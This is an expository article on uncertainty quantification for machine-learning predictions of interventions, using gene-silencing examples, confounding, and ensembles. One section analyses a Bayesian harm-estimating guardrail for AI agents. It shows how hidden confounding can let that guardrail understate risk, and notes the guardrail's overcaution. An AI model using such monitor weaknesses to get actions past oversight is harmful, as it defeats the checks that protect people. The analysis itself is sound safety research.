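# Uncertainty quantification when scientific machine-learning models predict the effects of interventions

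## What does an error bar promise, and what changes when the model must predict an action?

Uncertainty quantification is the branch of statistics and machine learning that estimates how far off each prediction may be. In science, these predictions increasingly concern actions. For example, a biologist might ask a trained model what a cell's other genes are doing when the cell happens to express one gene weakly, meaning that it makes few RNA copies of it. The biologist might also ask what the other genes will do after someone silences that gene in an ordinary cell. In the first case, the weak expression is a clue that the cell may belong to a certain type, lack nutrients, or be about to divide, each of which bears on the other genes. In the second case, the experimenter caused the low expression, so it gives no information about the cell's type or nutrition. The model's inputs can be identical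 in both cases, and so can the error bar it produces. If the training data came from untouched cells, they support that error bar only in the first case.

This mismatch is called *intervention shift*. The data change because someone sets a variable or alters the system, whereas the model learned from observation or from other interventions. Whether an error bar remains valid under this shift depends on what it was meant to guarantee.

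### What an interval promises, and how to check it

A *prediction interval* is a range that should contain the true outcome with a stated probability, such as 90%. The probability describes how often such intervals should contain the true outcome over many predictions. A single outcome is weak evidence of whether that probability is accurate, because even an ideal forecaster sometimes misses, as Valentin (2026) points out in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*. *Coverage* is the share of true outcomes that fall inside their prediction intervals. *Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and how often predictions are right.

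Suppose a model predicts a marker gene's expression, as a percentage of its level in untreated cells, after each of ten genes is silenced separately. Eight of the silenced genes code for enzymes, and two code for transcription factors, which are proteins that switch other genes on or off.

| Silenced gene | 50% interval | 80% interval | Outcome | Inside 50%? | Inside 80%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
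| Enzyme 1 | 95–105 | 90–110 | 103 | yes | yes |
| Enzyme 2 | 88–96 | 84–100 | 85 | no | yes |
| Enzyme 3 | 91–103 | 86–108 | 95 | yes | yes |
| Enzyme 4 | 99–111 | 94–116 | 113 | no | yes |
| Enzyme 5 | 82–94 | 77–99 | 90 | yes | yes |
| Enzyme 6 | 95–103 | 91–107 | 98 | yes | yes |
| Enzyme 7 | 88–100 | 83–105 | 86 | no | yes |
| Enzyme 8 | 96–106 | 92–110 | 102 | yes | yes |
| Transcription factor 1 | 84–96 | 79–101 | 52 | no | no |
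| Transcription factor 2 | 91–101 | 86–106 | 131 | no | no |

Five of the ten outcomes lie inside their 50% intervals and eight inside their 80% intervals, matching the stated frequencies, but ten cases are too few to prove much. The standard test treats each prediction as a coin toss that comes up "inside" with the stated probability, and calculates how improbable the observed count would be. A perfectly calibrated model would get six or fewer of ten outcomes inside its 80% intervals about 12% of the time. A model whose 80% intervals cover only 60% of outcomes would still get eight or more inside about 17% of the time. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) recommends reporting a Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact range for the true coverage given the count. For eight out of ten it runs from 44% to 97%, and for 80 out of 100 from 71% to 87%.

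Anyone who checks ten levels at once, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, may reject a perfect model up to 40% of the time, so Valentin divides the permitted risk by the number of levels. For predictions about actions, the relevant sample size is usually the number of different actions. A hundred cells with the same silenced gene share whatever the model got wrong about that gene, so they provide far fewer than a hundred independent tests.

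An interval can be wide for two unrelated reasons. *Aleatoric uncertainty* is randomness in the outcome that remains even for a perfect model with the same inputs. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from not knowing the right model, and suitable data could reduce it. McAfee and Barnes (2025), in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, illustrate the difference with El Niño, the recurrent warming of the tropical Pacific. Both physical and statistical models forecast it less accurately through the northern spring because the starting conditions contain little information, so even a competent model may assign probability to a wide range of outcomes then. A neural network, meanwhile, can estimate low randomness for ocean conditions it has learned almost nothing about. McAfee and Barnes object that climate researchers commonly treat the estimate of randomness as a measure of the model's confidence.

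The word "suitable" in the definition matters because more data may not reduce uncertainty about the effect of an intervention. Measuring another million unperturbed cells would show more precisely what correlates with low expression of a gene, but could leave the effect of silencing that gene as uncertain as before.

### Right on average, wrong for one kind of case

The invented model passes its coverage check even though both transcription factors fall far outside their 80% intervals. It has *marginal coverage*, which means that the interval C(X) contains the outcome Y with the stated probability on average over all inputs X. *Conditional coverage* requires the same probability at each input x. For a 90% interval, marginal coverage means P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 0.9, and conditional coverage means P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 0.9 for almost every x. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of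 distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor who gives each patient a range for how much a drug should lower their blood pressure. The ranges can be right for 95% of patients overall and wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right for slightly more than 95% of older patients.

No useful method can guarantee conditional coverage for every possible distribution of the data. Earlier proofs, which Barber and colleagues restate, show that such a method's intervals would have infinite expected length where inputs vary continuously. Without some assumption of smoothness, the outcome might jump at exactly the x in question, and no finite sample could rule that out. Even if intervals need only reach 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population, Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better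 than giving everybody a 99.5% interval. The remaining option is to check coverage within groups named in advance.

Pernot (2023), in *Calibration in Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification*, re-examined a neural network's predictions of the energy that holds a molecule together, for 13,885 small molecules. If the stated uncertainties are well calibrated, the squared errors, each divided by the square of its stated uncertainty, should average 1. They averaged 0.96. When the molecules were sorted by mass, calibration was decent in the main cluster, where the data were dense, but the stated uncertainties were probably too large for lighter molecules and slightly too small for heavier ones.

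That is a problem for anyone who plans to act, because the choice of action determines the kind of case they face. A laboratory that sees "80% coverage" in the table and then silences only transcription factors gets zero coverage, even though neither the cells nor the model has changed.

### Seeing and doing

In probability theory, p(y | x) is the distribution of an outcome y among cases where a variable x happened to have a given value. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a second expression, p(y | do(x)), for the distribution of y when someone forces x to that value. *Assumptions of IV Methods for Observational Epidemiology* (2010) explains both expressions this way. Pearl's stock example is a garden sprinkler. Someone who sees it running can infer that the season is dry and that it probably has not rained, but someone who switches it on learns nothing about the season by doing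 so.

The two expressions can give very different probabilities. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) gives a simple example. Let a hidden variable U be 1 with probability p, and let X and Y both copy U. Among observed cases with X = 1, Y is always 1. If X is forced to 1, Y still follows U, so it equals 1 only with probability p. With p = 0.3, a model that learned from observation would assign probability 1 to Y = 1, but after the action it would be right only 30% of the time.

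When there is a common cause c of x and y, and c covers everything that the two have in common in this way, the difference comes down to a set of weights:

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, c) · p(c | x)

p(y | do(x)) = Σ p(y | x, c) · p(c)

Both sums run over the values of c. The sum for observation weights each value by how often it occurs with x, and the sum for action weights it by how often it occurs overall. The second weighting means that if c becomes more common in the population, the average effect of the action changes even though the mechanism that produces y does not, as Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*. If nobody recorded c, the second sum can't be computed, whichever uncertainty method is used.

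Yeast supplies a real instance. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015) uses measurements of 6,170 yeast genes in 160 samples of untouched yeast and in 1,479 strains that each lack one gene. Two genes, A and B, both track a target gene Y closely. When experimenters deleted A, Y moved about as far as a straight line through the other data predicts. When they deleted B, Y stayed where it was, and the line was badly off. Each deletion is a single measurement, so this is an illustration more than a result. The same work then compares 39 targets for which the deleted gene was a cause with 269 for which it was not. Ordinary regression did well on the 39. On the 269 it suffered, and predicting the plain average of the target, with no genes as inputs at all, did comparatively well. (The 269 are cases with very strong correlations, chosen to be hard, so the ratio of 269 to 39 is no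 estimate of how often correlation misleads.)

In principle, predictions about interventions can be arbitrarily bad, even when the interventions are arbitrarily small, according to *From Dependence to Causation* (2016). In practice, they are often better. In *Fluctuation structure predicts genome-wide perturbation outcomes*, Kuznets-Speck, Schwartz and colleagues (2025) measured how genes rise and fall together in untouched cells, and used these covariances to reconstruct how whole cells respond when someone silences or activates a gene. Over 4,234 such perturbations, performance dropped 11-fold when they discarded the covariances between genes and kept only each gene's own variance. Data from untouched cells therefore does contain information about the effects of actions. However, the method fits the strength of each perturbation to the same response it then reconstructs, so "predicts" slightly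 overstates what it does. Covariance also treats cause and effect symmetrically, so it can't distinguish yeast gene A from yeast gene B.

### Four things an action can do to the data

Machine-learning researchers distinguish two kinds of change in data. In a *covariate shift*, the frequency of different inputs changes, but the relation between inputs and outcome stays the same. In a *mechanism shift*, that relation changes. There are four ways an action can cause one of these shifts.

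An intervention can push an input to a value that the training data rarely or never contain, such as a dose above any on record or an ocean warmer than any that instruments have measured. Under this covariate shift, the true relation between input and outcome extends to the new value, but the model has little or no evidence of what it looks like there.

An intervention can cut the link between a variable and its usual causes. Barboza and colleagues call this a hard intervention, and in a diagram of causes it erases every arrow that points into the variable. Suppose that doctors used to give a treatment mostly to severely ill patients, who recover less often, and a new policy gives it to everyone. If severity is among the model's inputs, the result is covariate shift, because treated patients with mild illness, formerly rare, become common. If severity is missing from the records, the relation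 between treatment and recovery changes in the recorded data. This is mechanism shift as defined above, even though the treatment acts on the body as it did before.

Other actions change a mechanism but leave all the arrows in place, which Barboza and colleagues call a soft intervention. Their example of a changed mechanism is a patient who becomes resistant to a drug. The dose still affects the outcome, but the dose-response curve changes. If the action changes the mechanism that produces the outcome, the result is mechanism shift, which can happen even when the inputs look normal. If it changes a mechanism further upstream and the model's inputs include all the direct causes of the outcome, only the inputs shift. An action that changes mechanisms in both places causes both shifts.

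Finally, an action can create a combination that never occurred. Laboratories may have silenced gene A and gene B many times each, but never together. This is still covariate shift, because the cell's machinery is unchanged, but it is severe. Giving more weight to similar past cases cannot help when there are none, and adding up the single effects is often wrong. In two data sets with double perturbations, Kuznets-Speck and colleagues found that a model with an interaction between the two genes beat simple addition in the vast majority of cases.

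These distinctions matter because shifts that look the same in the data can need different remedies. In *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) point out that a change in p(y | x) can come from an altered mechanism, a shift in a hidden common cause, or a change in who gets into the data, and that all three have the same statistical signature. They imagine a sepsis model that fails at a second hospital because the monitors there give different readings for the same patient. Investigators see that the inputs have shifted and reweight the data, the standard remedy for covariate shift, but performance barely improves because the measurements needed to be recalibrated.

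Real actions are also less precise than the idealized do(x). In a genome-wide silencing screen in human T cells, *Genome-scale mapping of variant, enhancer and gene function* reports that 79% of the guide molecules, which direct the silencing machinery to a target gene, significantly lowered that gene's expression. The rest did not measurably lower it. Silencing can also reduce the expression of the genes on either side of the target, and *Mapping information-rich genotype-phenotype landscapes with genome-scale Perturb-seq* includes a check for this. A model that treats the label "gene A silenced" as accurate inherits both problems.

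### When the training data already contain interventions

Predicting the effect of an action from observational data alone is the hardest version of the task. Many biological models face an easier version, in which they train on past interventions and must predict the effect of a new one. *MapPFN* (2026) writes the target as p(y | do(t), Y, C), where t is a perturbation not yet tried, Y stands for measurements of unperturbed cells, and C for the results of other perturbations in the same kind of cell. This version is easier because the training data already show what happens when an experimenter overrides a gene's normal regulation, including cases where correlation alone gives the wrong prediction.

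A fair test needs a *held-out intervention*, one with no data in the training or calibration sets. Setting aside random cells does not achieve that, since other cells with the same silenced gene stay in the training set. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) describes a proper split of the yeast data, in which the model trains on all the samples without deletions plus two thirds or four fifths of the deletions, and predicts the rest. Error bars require a further split. In *Partial Causal Structure Learning for Valid Selective Conformal Inference under Interventions*, Asiaee, Aryan and Long (2026) use some interventions to fit the model, others to measure how large its errors typically are, and a new one for the test. The typical error applies to the new intervention only if that intervention resembles one more draw from those used to measure the error. An intervention on a gene with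 an unusually central role may well not meet this condition.

How much this matters depends on the stakes of the action. In a screen that a laboratory can repeat, a failed interval means another round of experiments, whose results then go into the training data. Average coverage is also useful there, because over thousands of gene silencings it indicates how many shortlisted candidates will disappoint. Someone who plants a forest across a region, or gives a patient an irreversible treatment, acts only once, and good average coverage over other people's actions is little help if the intervals are unreliable for this kind of action. Large actions also tend to be furthest from the data. When Kuznets-Speck and colleagues tested their method on simulated gene networks, its accuracy fell steadily as the perturbation grew stronger and as more genes changed at once.

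## What can observational data never tell the error bar?

Suppose a biologist measures the expression X of one gene and the growth rate Y in many untouched cells, both as deviations from the average. The supply of a nutrient, U, drives both quantities, but nobody recorded it. Let U follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1), and let

X = U + noise

Y = 2U + noise

where the two noises are normal, independent of each other and of U, and have variance 1. The gene has no effect on growth, so an experimenter who forces X up or down leaves Y as it was.

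### An interval that is right for every observed cell

The slope from regressing Y on X is their covariance divided by the variance of X. The covariance is 2, because X and Y share only U, and the variance of X is 1 + 1 = 2, so the slope is 1 and the model predicts Y = X. Its error, Y − X, is U plus Y's noise minus X's noise, which has variance 3. A normal variable stays within 1.645 standard deviations of its mean 90% of the time, so the 90% prediction interval is X ± 1.645 × √3, or X ± 2.85.

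In new untouched cells, this interval covers 90% of outcomes at every value of X, because growth among cells observed at X = x is normal with mean x and variance 3. The model therefore has conditional coverage given X and will pass any calibration check that sorts untouched cells by X.

If an experimenter instead assigns X at random from the same distribution, X no longer carries information about U. The variance of the prediction error is then the variance of Y (4 + 1 = 5) plus the variance of X (2), or 7. The half-width of 2.85 is now 1.08 standard deviations of the error, and coverage falls to about 72%. If the experimenter sets X to 3 in every cell, the interval runs from 0.15 to 5.85, while Y still has mean 0 and variance 5. More than half of the outcomes fall below the interval, and coverage is about 47%. A correct 90% interval would run from −3.7 to 3.7.

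In the randomized case, the distribution of the input did not change, so comparing old and new inputs shows nothing unusual, and reweighting for covariate shift gives every cell a weight of 1. The experiment caused a mechanism shift in the recorded data because those data do not include U.

More data makes the analyst more certain of a wrong estimate. The standard error of the slope is √(3/(2n)) for n cells, so it shrinks as n grows. The true effect is 0, but the 90% confidence interval for the slope typically runs from about 0.80 to 1.20 with 100 cells, from 0.98 to 1.02 with 10,000, and from 0.998 to 1.002 with a million.

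### Why the data fit every possible effect

A very different causal model produces the same data. Suppose there is no hidden cause, X has variance 2, and Y = X + noise of variance 3. X and Y again follow a joint normal distribution with variances 2 and 5 and covariance 2, which, together with the means, fully determine the distribution. No test on untouched cells can therefore distinguish this "effect model" from the true "hidden-cause model", yet setting X to 3 raises average growth by 3 in the effect model and by 0 in the hidden-cause model.

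Even with unlimited observational data, the effect of X on growth could be any real number b. We can write Y = bX + R, where R collects all the other causes of growth. R matches the data if it has a covariance of 2 − 2b with X and a variance of 2(1 − b)² + 3. The implied correlation between X and R is between −1 and 1 for every b, so some hidden cause can supply it.

A causal question is *identifiable* if unlimited data of the kind available would determine its answer. Observational data alone generally would not, which Bellot (2026), in *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds*, describes as an impossibility result in the background of every causal problem. Taufiq (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*, distinguishes identifiability from statistical uncertainty, which comes from finite samples and imperfect models. *Multiple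 Regression Analysis of Unmeasured Confounding* (2025) draws a similar contrast between ordinary confidence intervals, which cover uncertainty due to unmeasured individuals, and "confounding intervals", which cover uncertainty due to unmeasured attributes.

*What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) derives the size of the error for a treatment that people either receive or don't. In its model, the observed difference between treated and untreated people equals the true effect plus a bias. The bias is the strength of U's effect on the outcome times the difference in average U between the two groups. The same arithmetic applies to the cells. Each extra unit of observed X goes with half a unit more of U, and each unit of U raises growth by 2, so the bias is 2 × ½ = 1 per unit of X, which accounts for the whole slope.

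The standard split into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty does not reveal the problem. The regression's aleatoric estimate is the full residual variance of 3, although only 1 comes from noise in growth and the other 2 come from the unrecorded nutrient. *Quantifying Ignorance in Individual-Level Causal-Effect Estimates under Hidden Confounding* (Jesson, Mindermann and colleagues, 2021) shows the same failure for epistemic uncertainty in a simulated example. Many functions are drawn from a Bayesian model's posterior, its distribution over explanations after seeing the data. They agree with one another wherever there are training data, but all of them are off from the true effect by a similar amount.

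### Assumptions that restore a single answer

If the biologist had recorded U, the problem would disappear. A regression on both X and U gives X a coefficient of 0, and averaging over the distribution of U gives the correct interval of −3.7 to 3.7. This adjustment requires *no hidden confounding*, meaning that the records contain every common cause of the action and the outcome. In medicine, Taufiq explains, the data must capture all the information clinicians use to choose a treatment. *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (2014) describes the condition as exchangeability, using the example of someone deciding whether to take aspirin. That person must be able to regard themselves as one more draw both from the patients who took it and from those who did not. The engineered cells don't meet this condition, because cells observed at X = 3 have an average U of 1.5, while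 cells set to X = 3 have an average U of 0.

The analyst also needs *overlap*, meaning that every kind of case had some chance of each action. Even with U on record, cells with U = −2 almost never show X = 3, a value five standard deviations above their average, so a prediction for that combination depends on assuming a linear relation. Recording more about each patient makes hidden confounding less likely, but it also makes the treatment easier to predict, which reduces overlap. Jesson and colleagues note that lack of overlap is especially common in such detailed data. Epistemic uncertainty can at least flag a lack of overlap. *Identifying Causal-Effect Inference Failure with Uncertainty-Aware Models* (2020) uses disagreement between plausible functions to find patients for whom one or both treatment groups lack data, while assuming no hidden confounding.

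Even when some confounders are unrecorded, it can help to know the causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (Pearl, 2013) gives an efficient procedure for determining whether, under a given graph, the recorded variables suffice to compute an effect, with no assumption about the shape of the relations. Assumptions about noise can also help. *Using Heteroscedasticity for Causal Discovery under Hidden Confounding* (2026) presents a method that uses noise whose variance differs between cases. This method would not help in the cell example, because the variances there are constant.

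The data alone do not establish any of these assumptions. Greenland (2010), in *Relaxation Penalties and Priors for Plausible Modeling of Nonidentified Bias Sources*, argues that, with few exceptions, observational data in the health and social sciences identify no parameter without "assumptions of uncertain status". The cell example supports this. The usual error bar covers only the uncertainty that remains once the assumption is taken as certain.

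### Replacing the answer with a range

*Partial identification* gives a range of effects rather than a single estimate, from the lowest to the highest among all causal models that fit the data and the stated assumptions. For a yes-or-no treatment and outcome, Bellot writes this as a small optimization problem. Each person belongs to one of four types, according to what would happen to them with and without the treatment. The data fix the combined size of certain groups of types, and the optimization varies the size of each type within those totals to find the smallest and largest possible effects.

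Without further assumptions, observational data can only place the share of people who would recover if everyone were treated between two bounds. The lower bound is the share if none of the untreated people would have recovered with treatment, and the upper bound is the share if all of them would have. The resulting range for the average effect always has width 1 and includes zero, so it can never show whether the treatment helps. Extra assumptions narrow these ranges. In Bellot's job-training example, the employment rate if everyone were trained lies between 0.557 and 0.857, assuming that training never leaves anyone unemployed who would otherwise have had a job.

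Even wide bounds can refute a model. Taufiq develops bounds that hold under any amount of confounding and uses them to test digital twins, which are simulations meant to predict how a real system, such as a patient, responds to actions. If a twin's prediction falls outside the bounds, hidden confounding cannot explain the discrepancy.

*Sensitivity analysis* narrows the range by limiting how strong the hidden confounding may be. In the cell example, a natural measure is the correlation between X and the other causes of growth. If this correlation is at most r in size, the slopes that fit the data run over 1 ± √1.5 × r/√(1 − r²):

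| Largest correlation allowed | Slopes that fit the data |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 exactly |
| 0.3 | 0.61 to 1.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 to 1.71 |
| 0.632 (the true value) | 0 to 2 |
| 0.8 | −0.63 to 2.63 |

Someone who chooses 0.5, thinking it generous, will still exclude the true value. The range also doesn't come with probabilities, because the data give no reason to think values near its middle are more likely than values near its ends.

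Jesson and colleagues compute ranges of this kind for individual patients and call them ignorance intervals. They express hidden confounding as a factor Γ, which limits how far the odds of treatment may depend on a patient's unseen outcome after accounting for the records. If half of the patients with a given record receive the drug, Γ = 2 allows the true probability for one of them to be anywhere from one third to two thirds. Γ = 1 means no hidden confounding. The interval widens as Γ grows, and also where a set of neural networks disagrees because data are scarce. Conformal prediction intervals for outcomes can be widened in a similar way.

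Simulations by Jesson and colleagues suggest that underestimating confounding does much more damage than overestimating it. The rule was to treat a patient only if the whole interval indicated a benefit, and the score was the squared gap between the rule's average loss and that of ideal decisions, multiplied by 100. When the true Γ was about 4.5 and the analyst assumed about 1.6, the score was 3.99, against 0.13 for the correct Γ. When the true Γ was 1.6 and the analyst assumed 4.5, it was 0.38, against 0.07. This difference presumably depends on how harmful it is to leave patients untreated, which was the default. In a second test, they deleted one variable from a benchmark on infant health and withheld the most uncertain recommendations. Errors on the rest fell most when the measure of uncertainty included both confounding and scarcity of data.

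The value of Γ has to come from outside the data, so researchers often report the smallest Γ at which the interval reaches zero and let readers judge whether confounding that strong is plausible. The survey *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) reports that pretrained neural networks can now produce such bounds directly. This saves computing time, but someone must still choose Γ.

*Uncertainty-aware Causal Decision Making via Effect Bound Decomposition* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to tell whether more data of the same kind would narrow a wide range of possible effects, when the variables are discrete and the graph is known. The method computes the range of effects for every distribution consistent with the sample, then takes the effects that all these ranges share. If the shared effects include both positive and negative values, then, with a chosen probability such as 95%,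 even infinitely many further observations would not determine the sign of the effect. The investigator should then record more variables or run an experiment.

### Averaging over causal graphs

Bayesian causal discovery puts probabilities on the causal models themselves. The analyst starts with a prior over graphs, updates it on the data D, and averages the predictions:

p(y | do(x), D) = Σ p(y | do(x), G, D) · p(G | D)

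where the sum runs over graphs G. An interval from this average includes uncertainty about which causal story is true, which the regression interval leaves out.

The difficulty lies in p(G | D). Graphs are *Markov equivalent* if they imply the same conditional independencies among the variables. The simplest pair is X → Y and Y → X. *Computationally and statistically efficient learning of causal Bayes nets using path queries* (2017) points out that these two graphs imply different effects on Y of changing X. In *The relative value of interventional and observational samples*, Lungu, Dhir and colleagues (2026) analyze the posterior for this pair when relations are linear and noise is normal. As data accumulate, the probability of the true graph settles at a value that depends on the true parameters and the priors, rather than approaching 1. With the standard priors, which score equivalent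 graphs equally, the two graphs keep the relative probabilities the analyst gave them before seeing the data.

Like the hidden-cause model, the graph Y → X predicts that acting on X has no effect on Y. If the analyst starts by giving Y → X and X → Y equal weight, then with plenty of data the averaged 90% interval for X set to 3 runs from −2.9 to 5.3 and covers about 89% of the true outcomes. If the analyst instead starts out 95% sure of X → Y, the interval runs from −0.3 to 5.8 and covers about 55%. Observing a million more cells without intervention would not change either result. Averaging therefore helps a great deal here, but only if the analyst gives both graphs substantial weight at the start.

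By contrast, each cell in which the experimenter sets X to 3 multiplies the odds in favour of "no effect" by nearly 5 on (geometric) average, so two such cells typically outweigh the 19-to-1 prior. This agrees with the general result of Lungu and colleagues, who prove that the posterior for two connected variables approaches certainty exponentially fast once the data include experiments. They also find that observations are still useful when the intervention is gentle and the signal moderate, because untouched cases help to establish how much the outcome varies without intervention.

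An analyst can also break the tie by making an assumption about the noise. Lungu and colleagues cite proofs that the direction becomes identifiable if the noise is not normal, or if all noise terms have the same variance. But these assumptions can lead the analyst to the wrong direction. In the cell example, the noise variances are 2 and 3 under X → Y, and 5 and 1.2 under Y → X. An analyst who assumes equal variances would choose X → Y because its variances are closer to equal, even if Y → X were true.

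The number of equivalent graphs can grow exponentially with the number of variables, and *Sample Efficient Bayesian Learning of Causal Graphs from Interventions* (2024) notes that exact updating then becomes intractable. Even with experiments, some graphs may remain indistinguishable when nobody knows exactly which variables an intervention changed, as can happen with a drug. *Bayesian Causal Discovery from Unknown General Interventions* (Mascaro and Castelletti, 2023) constructs priors that treat those graphs alike.

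### A safety bound that rests on the posterior

One proposal for making AI systems safe depends on such a posterior. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, consider a guardrail that estimates the probability of harm before an AI system acts and blocks the action if the risk is too high. The guardrail holds a posterior over theories of the world and looks for the highest probability of harm under any theory that is still plausible. It does not average the theories' predictions, because the other theories would then outweigh a correct theory in the minority.

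Bengio and colleagues prove two main versions of the bound. Both require that the true theory belong to a countable set and have a prior probability above zero. The first version also assumes that observations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution and that different theories imply different distributions over observations. The posterior then converges on the true theory, and after enough data, the risk under the theory that maximizes posterior times harm is never lower than the true risk. The second version drops both additional assumptions. It ranks theories by posterior probability and keeps each theory whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory always stays in this set and the highest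 risk within the set is a valid bound.

In the cell example, "harm" means below-average growth (Y < 0), and the proposed action is to set X to 3. The probability of harm is about 4% under the effect model and 50% under the hidden-cause model, which is the true one.

The version for independent draws fails here because the two models are the same distribution over observations and so count as one theory. Bengio and colleagues obtain the outcome probabilities for an action by conditioning on it in a fully observed environment, where conditioning and acting give the same probabilities. In this example, conditioning on X = 3 gives 4%, which is correct for the next untouched cell found at X = 3 but wrong for a cell engineered to have X = 3. The usual fallback when the true theory is missing doesn't help either, because the posterior then converges on the theories whose predictions of the data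 are closest to the true theory's, and the effect model's predictions match those exactly.

The other version does better if each theory also specifies what happens when someone sets X. Suppose the guardrail assigns 95% probability to the effect model and 5% to the hidden-cause model. Data from untouched cells never change that split. Averaging the two models gives a risk of about 6%, so a guardrail with a 10% limit allows the action. The cautious rule with δ = 0.1 requires α below 0.005, so it keeps both models, reports a 50% risk and blocks the action. With α = 0.1, it would drop the hidden-cause model and report 4%. The bound can therefore hold even without identifiability, but only if α is small enough for the true theory, whose prior probability nobody knows.

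Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a simulated game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten options and the game ends in an explosion if a reward is too large. With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, and with α near 1, explosions were frequent. The agent based its choices on its own recorded observations, so nothing hidden influenced both choice and reward, and the game does not test the failure described here. It does illustrate overcaution, which confounding would worsen. In the cell example, a model with a slope of −2 fits the data as well as the others and gives a risk of about 90%, and steeper negative slopes give risks closer to 100%. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem. Some theories may wrongly predict harm yet remain consistent with an arbitrarily large data set, and in the cell example only the prior or an experiment on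 X could rule them out.

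## Do ensembles and Bayesian neural networks become less certain when an action moves the system?

Researchers rarely average over causal graphs. They usually fit many versions of one model to the same recorded variables and compare the predictions. When an action moves the inputs to a different region, the error bar widens only if the versions disagree there, so it can stay narrow even when all of them are wrong.

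### How an ensemble makes an error bar

A *deep ensemble* is a group of neural networks trained independently on the same data. As McAfee and Barnes explain, the networks generally share one architecture and differ only in their random starting weights and the order in which they process the training examples. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), each network outputs a probability distribution and is trained with a *proper scoring rule*, a penalty that is lowest on average when the predicted distribution matches the true one.

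For a numerical outcome, network m outputs a mean μₘ and a variance σₘ². The ensemble averages the M distributions, and the variance of that average splits exactly into two parts:

total variance = (1/M) Σ σₘ² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ̄)²

where μ̄ is the average of the means. The mean of the variances estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The variance of the means serves as the estimate of epistemic uncertainty, and its square root is the *ensemble spread*.

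Suppose five networks predict a marker gene's expression, as a percentage of its level in untreated cells, after someone silences gene A. Their predicted variances are 18, 20, 21, 22 and 24, which average 21. Their predicted means are 88, 90, 91, 92 and 94, which average 91 and have a variance of (9 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 9)/5 = 4. The total variance is 21 + 4 = 25, so the standard deviation is 5 and the 90% interval is 91 ± 1.645 × 5, or about 83 to 99. The table compares gene A, which resembles genes in the training data, with genes B and C, which do not. The predicted variances average 21 for all three genes.

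| Silenced gene | Five predicted means | Variance of the means | Total variance | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88, 90, 91, 92, 94 | 4 | 25 | 83–99 |
| B | 70, 80, 85, 90, 100 | 100 | 121 | 67–103 |
| C | 90, 91, 91, 91, 92 | 0.4 | 21.4 | 83–99 |

For gene B, the interval widens as it should. Now suppose gene C is a transcription factor and the marker actually falls to 52. The networks agree almost perfectly, so the interval is as narrow as for the familiar gene A. An identity that holds for any outcome y shows what the spread leaves out:

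(1/M) Σ (μₘ − y)² = (μ̄ − y)² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ̄)²

The average squared error of the individual networks equals the squared error of their average plus the variance of their means. The spread measures only the variance, which is 0.4 for gene C, while the squared error of the average is 1,521.

### Dropout, variational networks and Gaussian processes

Other methods avoid training several networks. *Dropout* randomly switches off some of a network's units at each training step. *Monte Carlo dropout* trains one network this way and keeps switching off units at prediction time, so 100 passes of the same input give 100 slightly different predictions. The analyst combines these with the same variance formula. But the 100 versions of the network share one set of trained weights, and how much they differ depends partly on the dropout rate the analyst chooses.

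To train a *Bayesian neural network*, the analyst updates a prior distribution over its weights using the data. Computing the exact posterior is intractable for large networks, so *variational inference* fits a simpler distribution to it, usually a separate normal distribution for each weight. The analyst then draws many networks from the fitted distribution. McAfee and Barnes note that this simplification is often too severe for the method to beat deep ensembles. The true posterior has many separate peaks, and members of an ensemble can reach different ones.

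A *Gaussian process* puts the prior on functions instead of weights. Its *kernel* specifies how strongly the outcomes at two inputs should resemble each other, given the distance between them. A common kernel has a prior variance s² and a length-scale ℓ. After a single noise-free measurement, the variance of a prediction at distance d from it is

s² × (1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²))

If a biologist has measured the effect of one drug dose, the variance at that dose is 0. It rises to 22% of s² half a length-scale away, 63% at one length-scale and 98% at two. Far from the data, the prediction returns to the prior mean.

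This behaviour seems appropriate for an intervention, but the kernel sets how quickly the variance rises. If the length-scale were three times as long, the variance at the same dose would be about 10% of s² instead of 63%. Measured outcomes do not appear in the formula and affect the variance only indirectly, when the analyst tunes s and ℓ to the training data. The variance therefore depends on how far an action moves the recorded inputs, not on whether the relation between inputs and outcome has changed.

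### Agreement is weak evidence of accuracy

All of these methods would fail on the cells with the unrecorded nutrient. Given plenty of untouched cells, an ensemble, a Bayesian network and a Gaussian process all converge on the regression line from the previous section. When an experimenter sets X to 3, they therefore all give roughly the same overconfident interval as that regression, and training another hundred networks would not correct it.

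The networks in an ensemble can also make similar errors when no variable is hidden but the action goes beyond the data. Networks built from the common ReLU unit, which outputs max(0, z) for a weighted sum z of its inputs, eventually extrapolate in straight lines. If the members learned similar slopes at the edge of the data, their predictions continue in similar directions, even if the true response levels off at the next dose.

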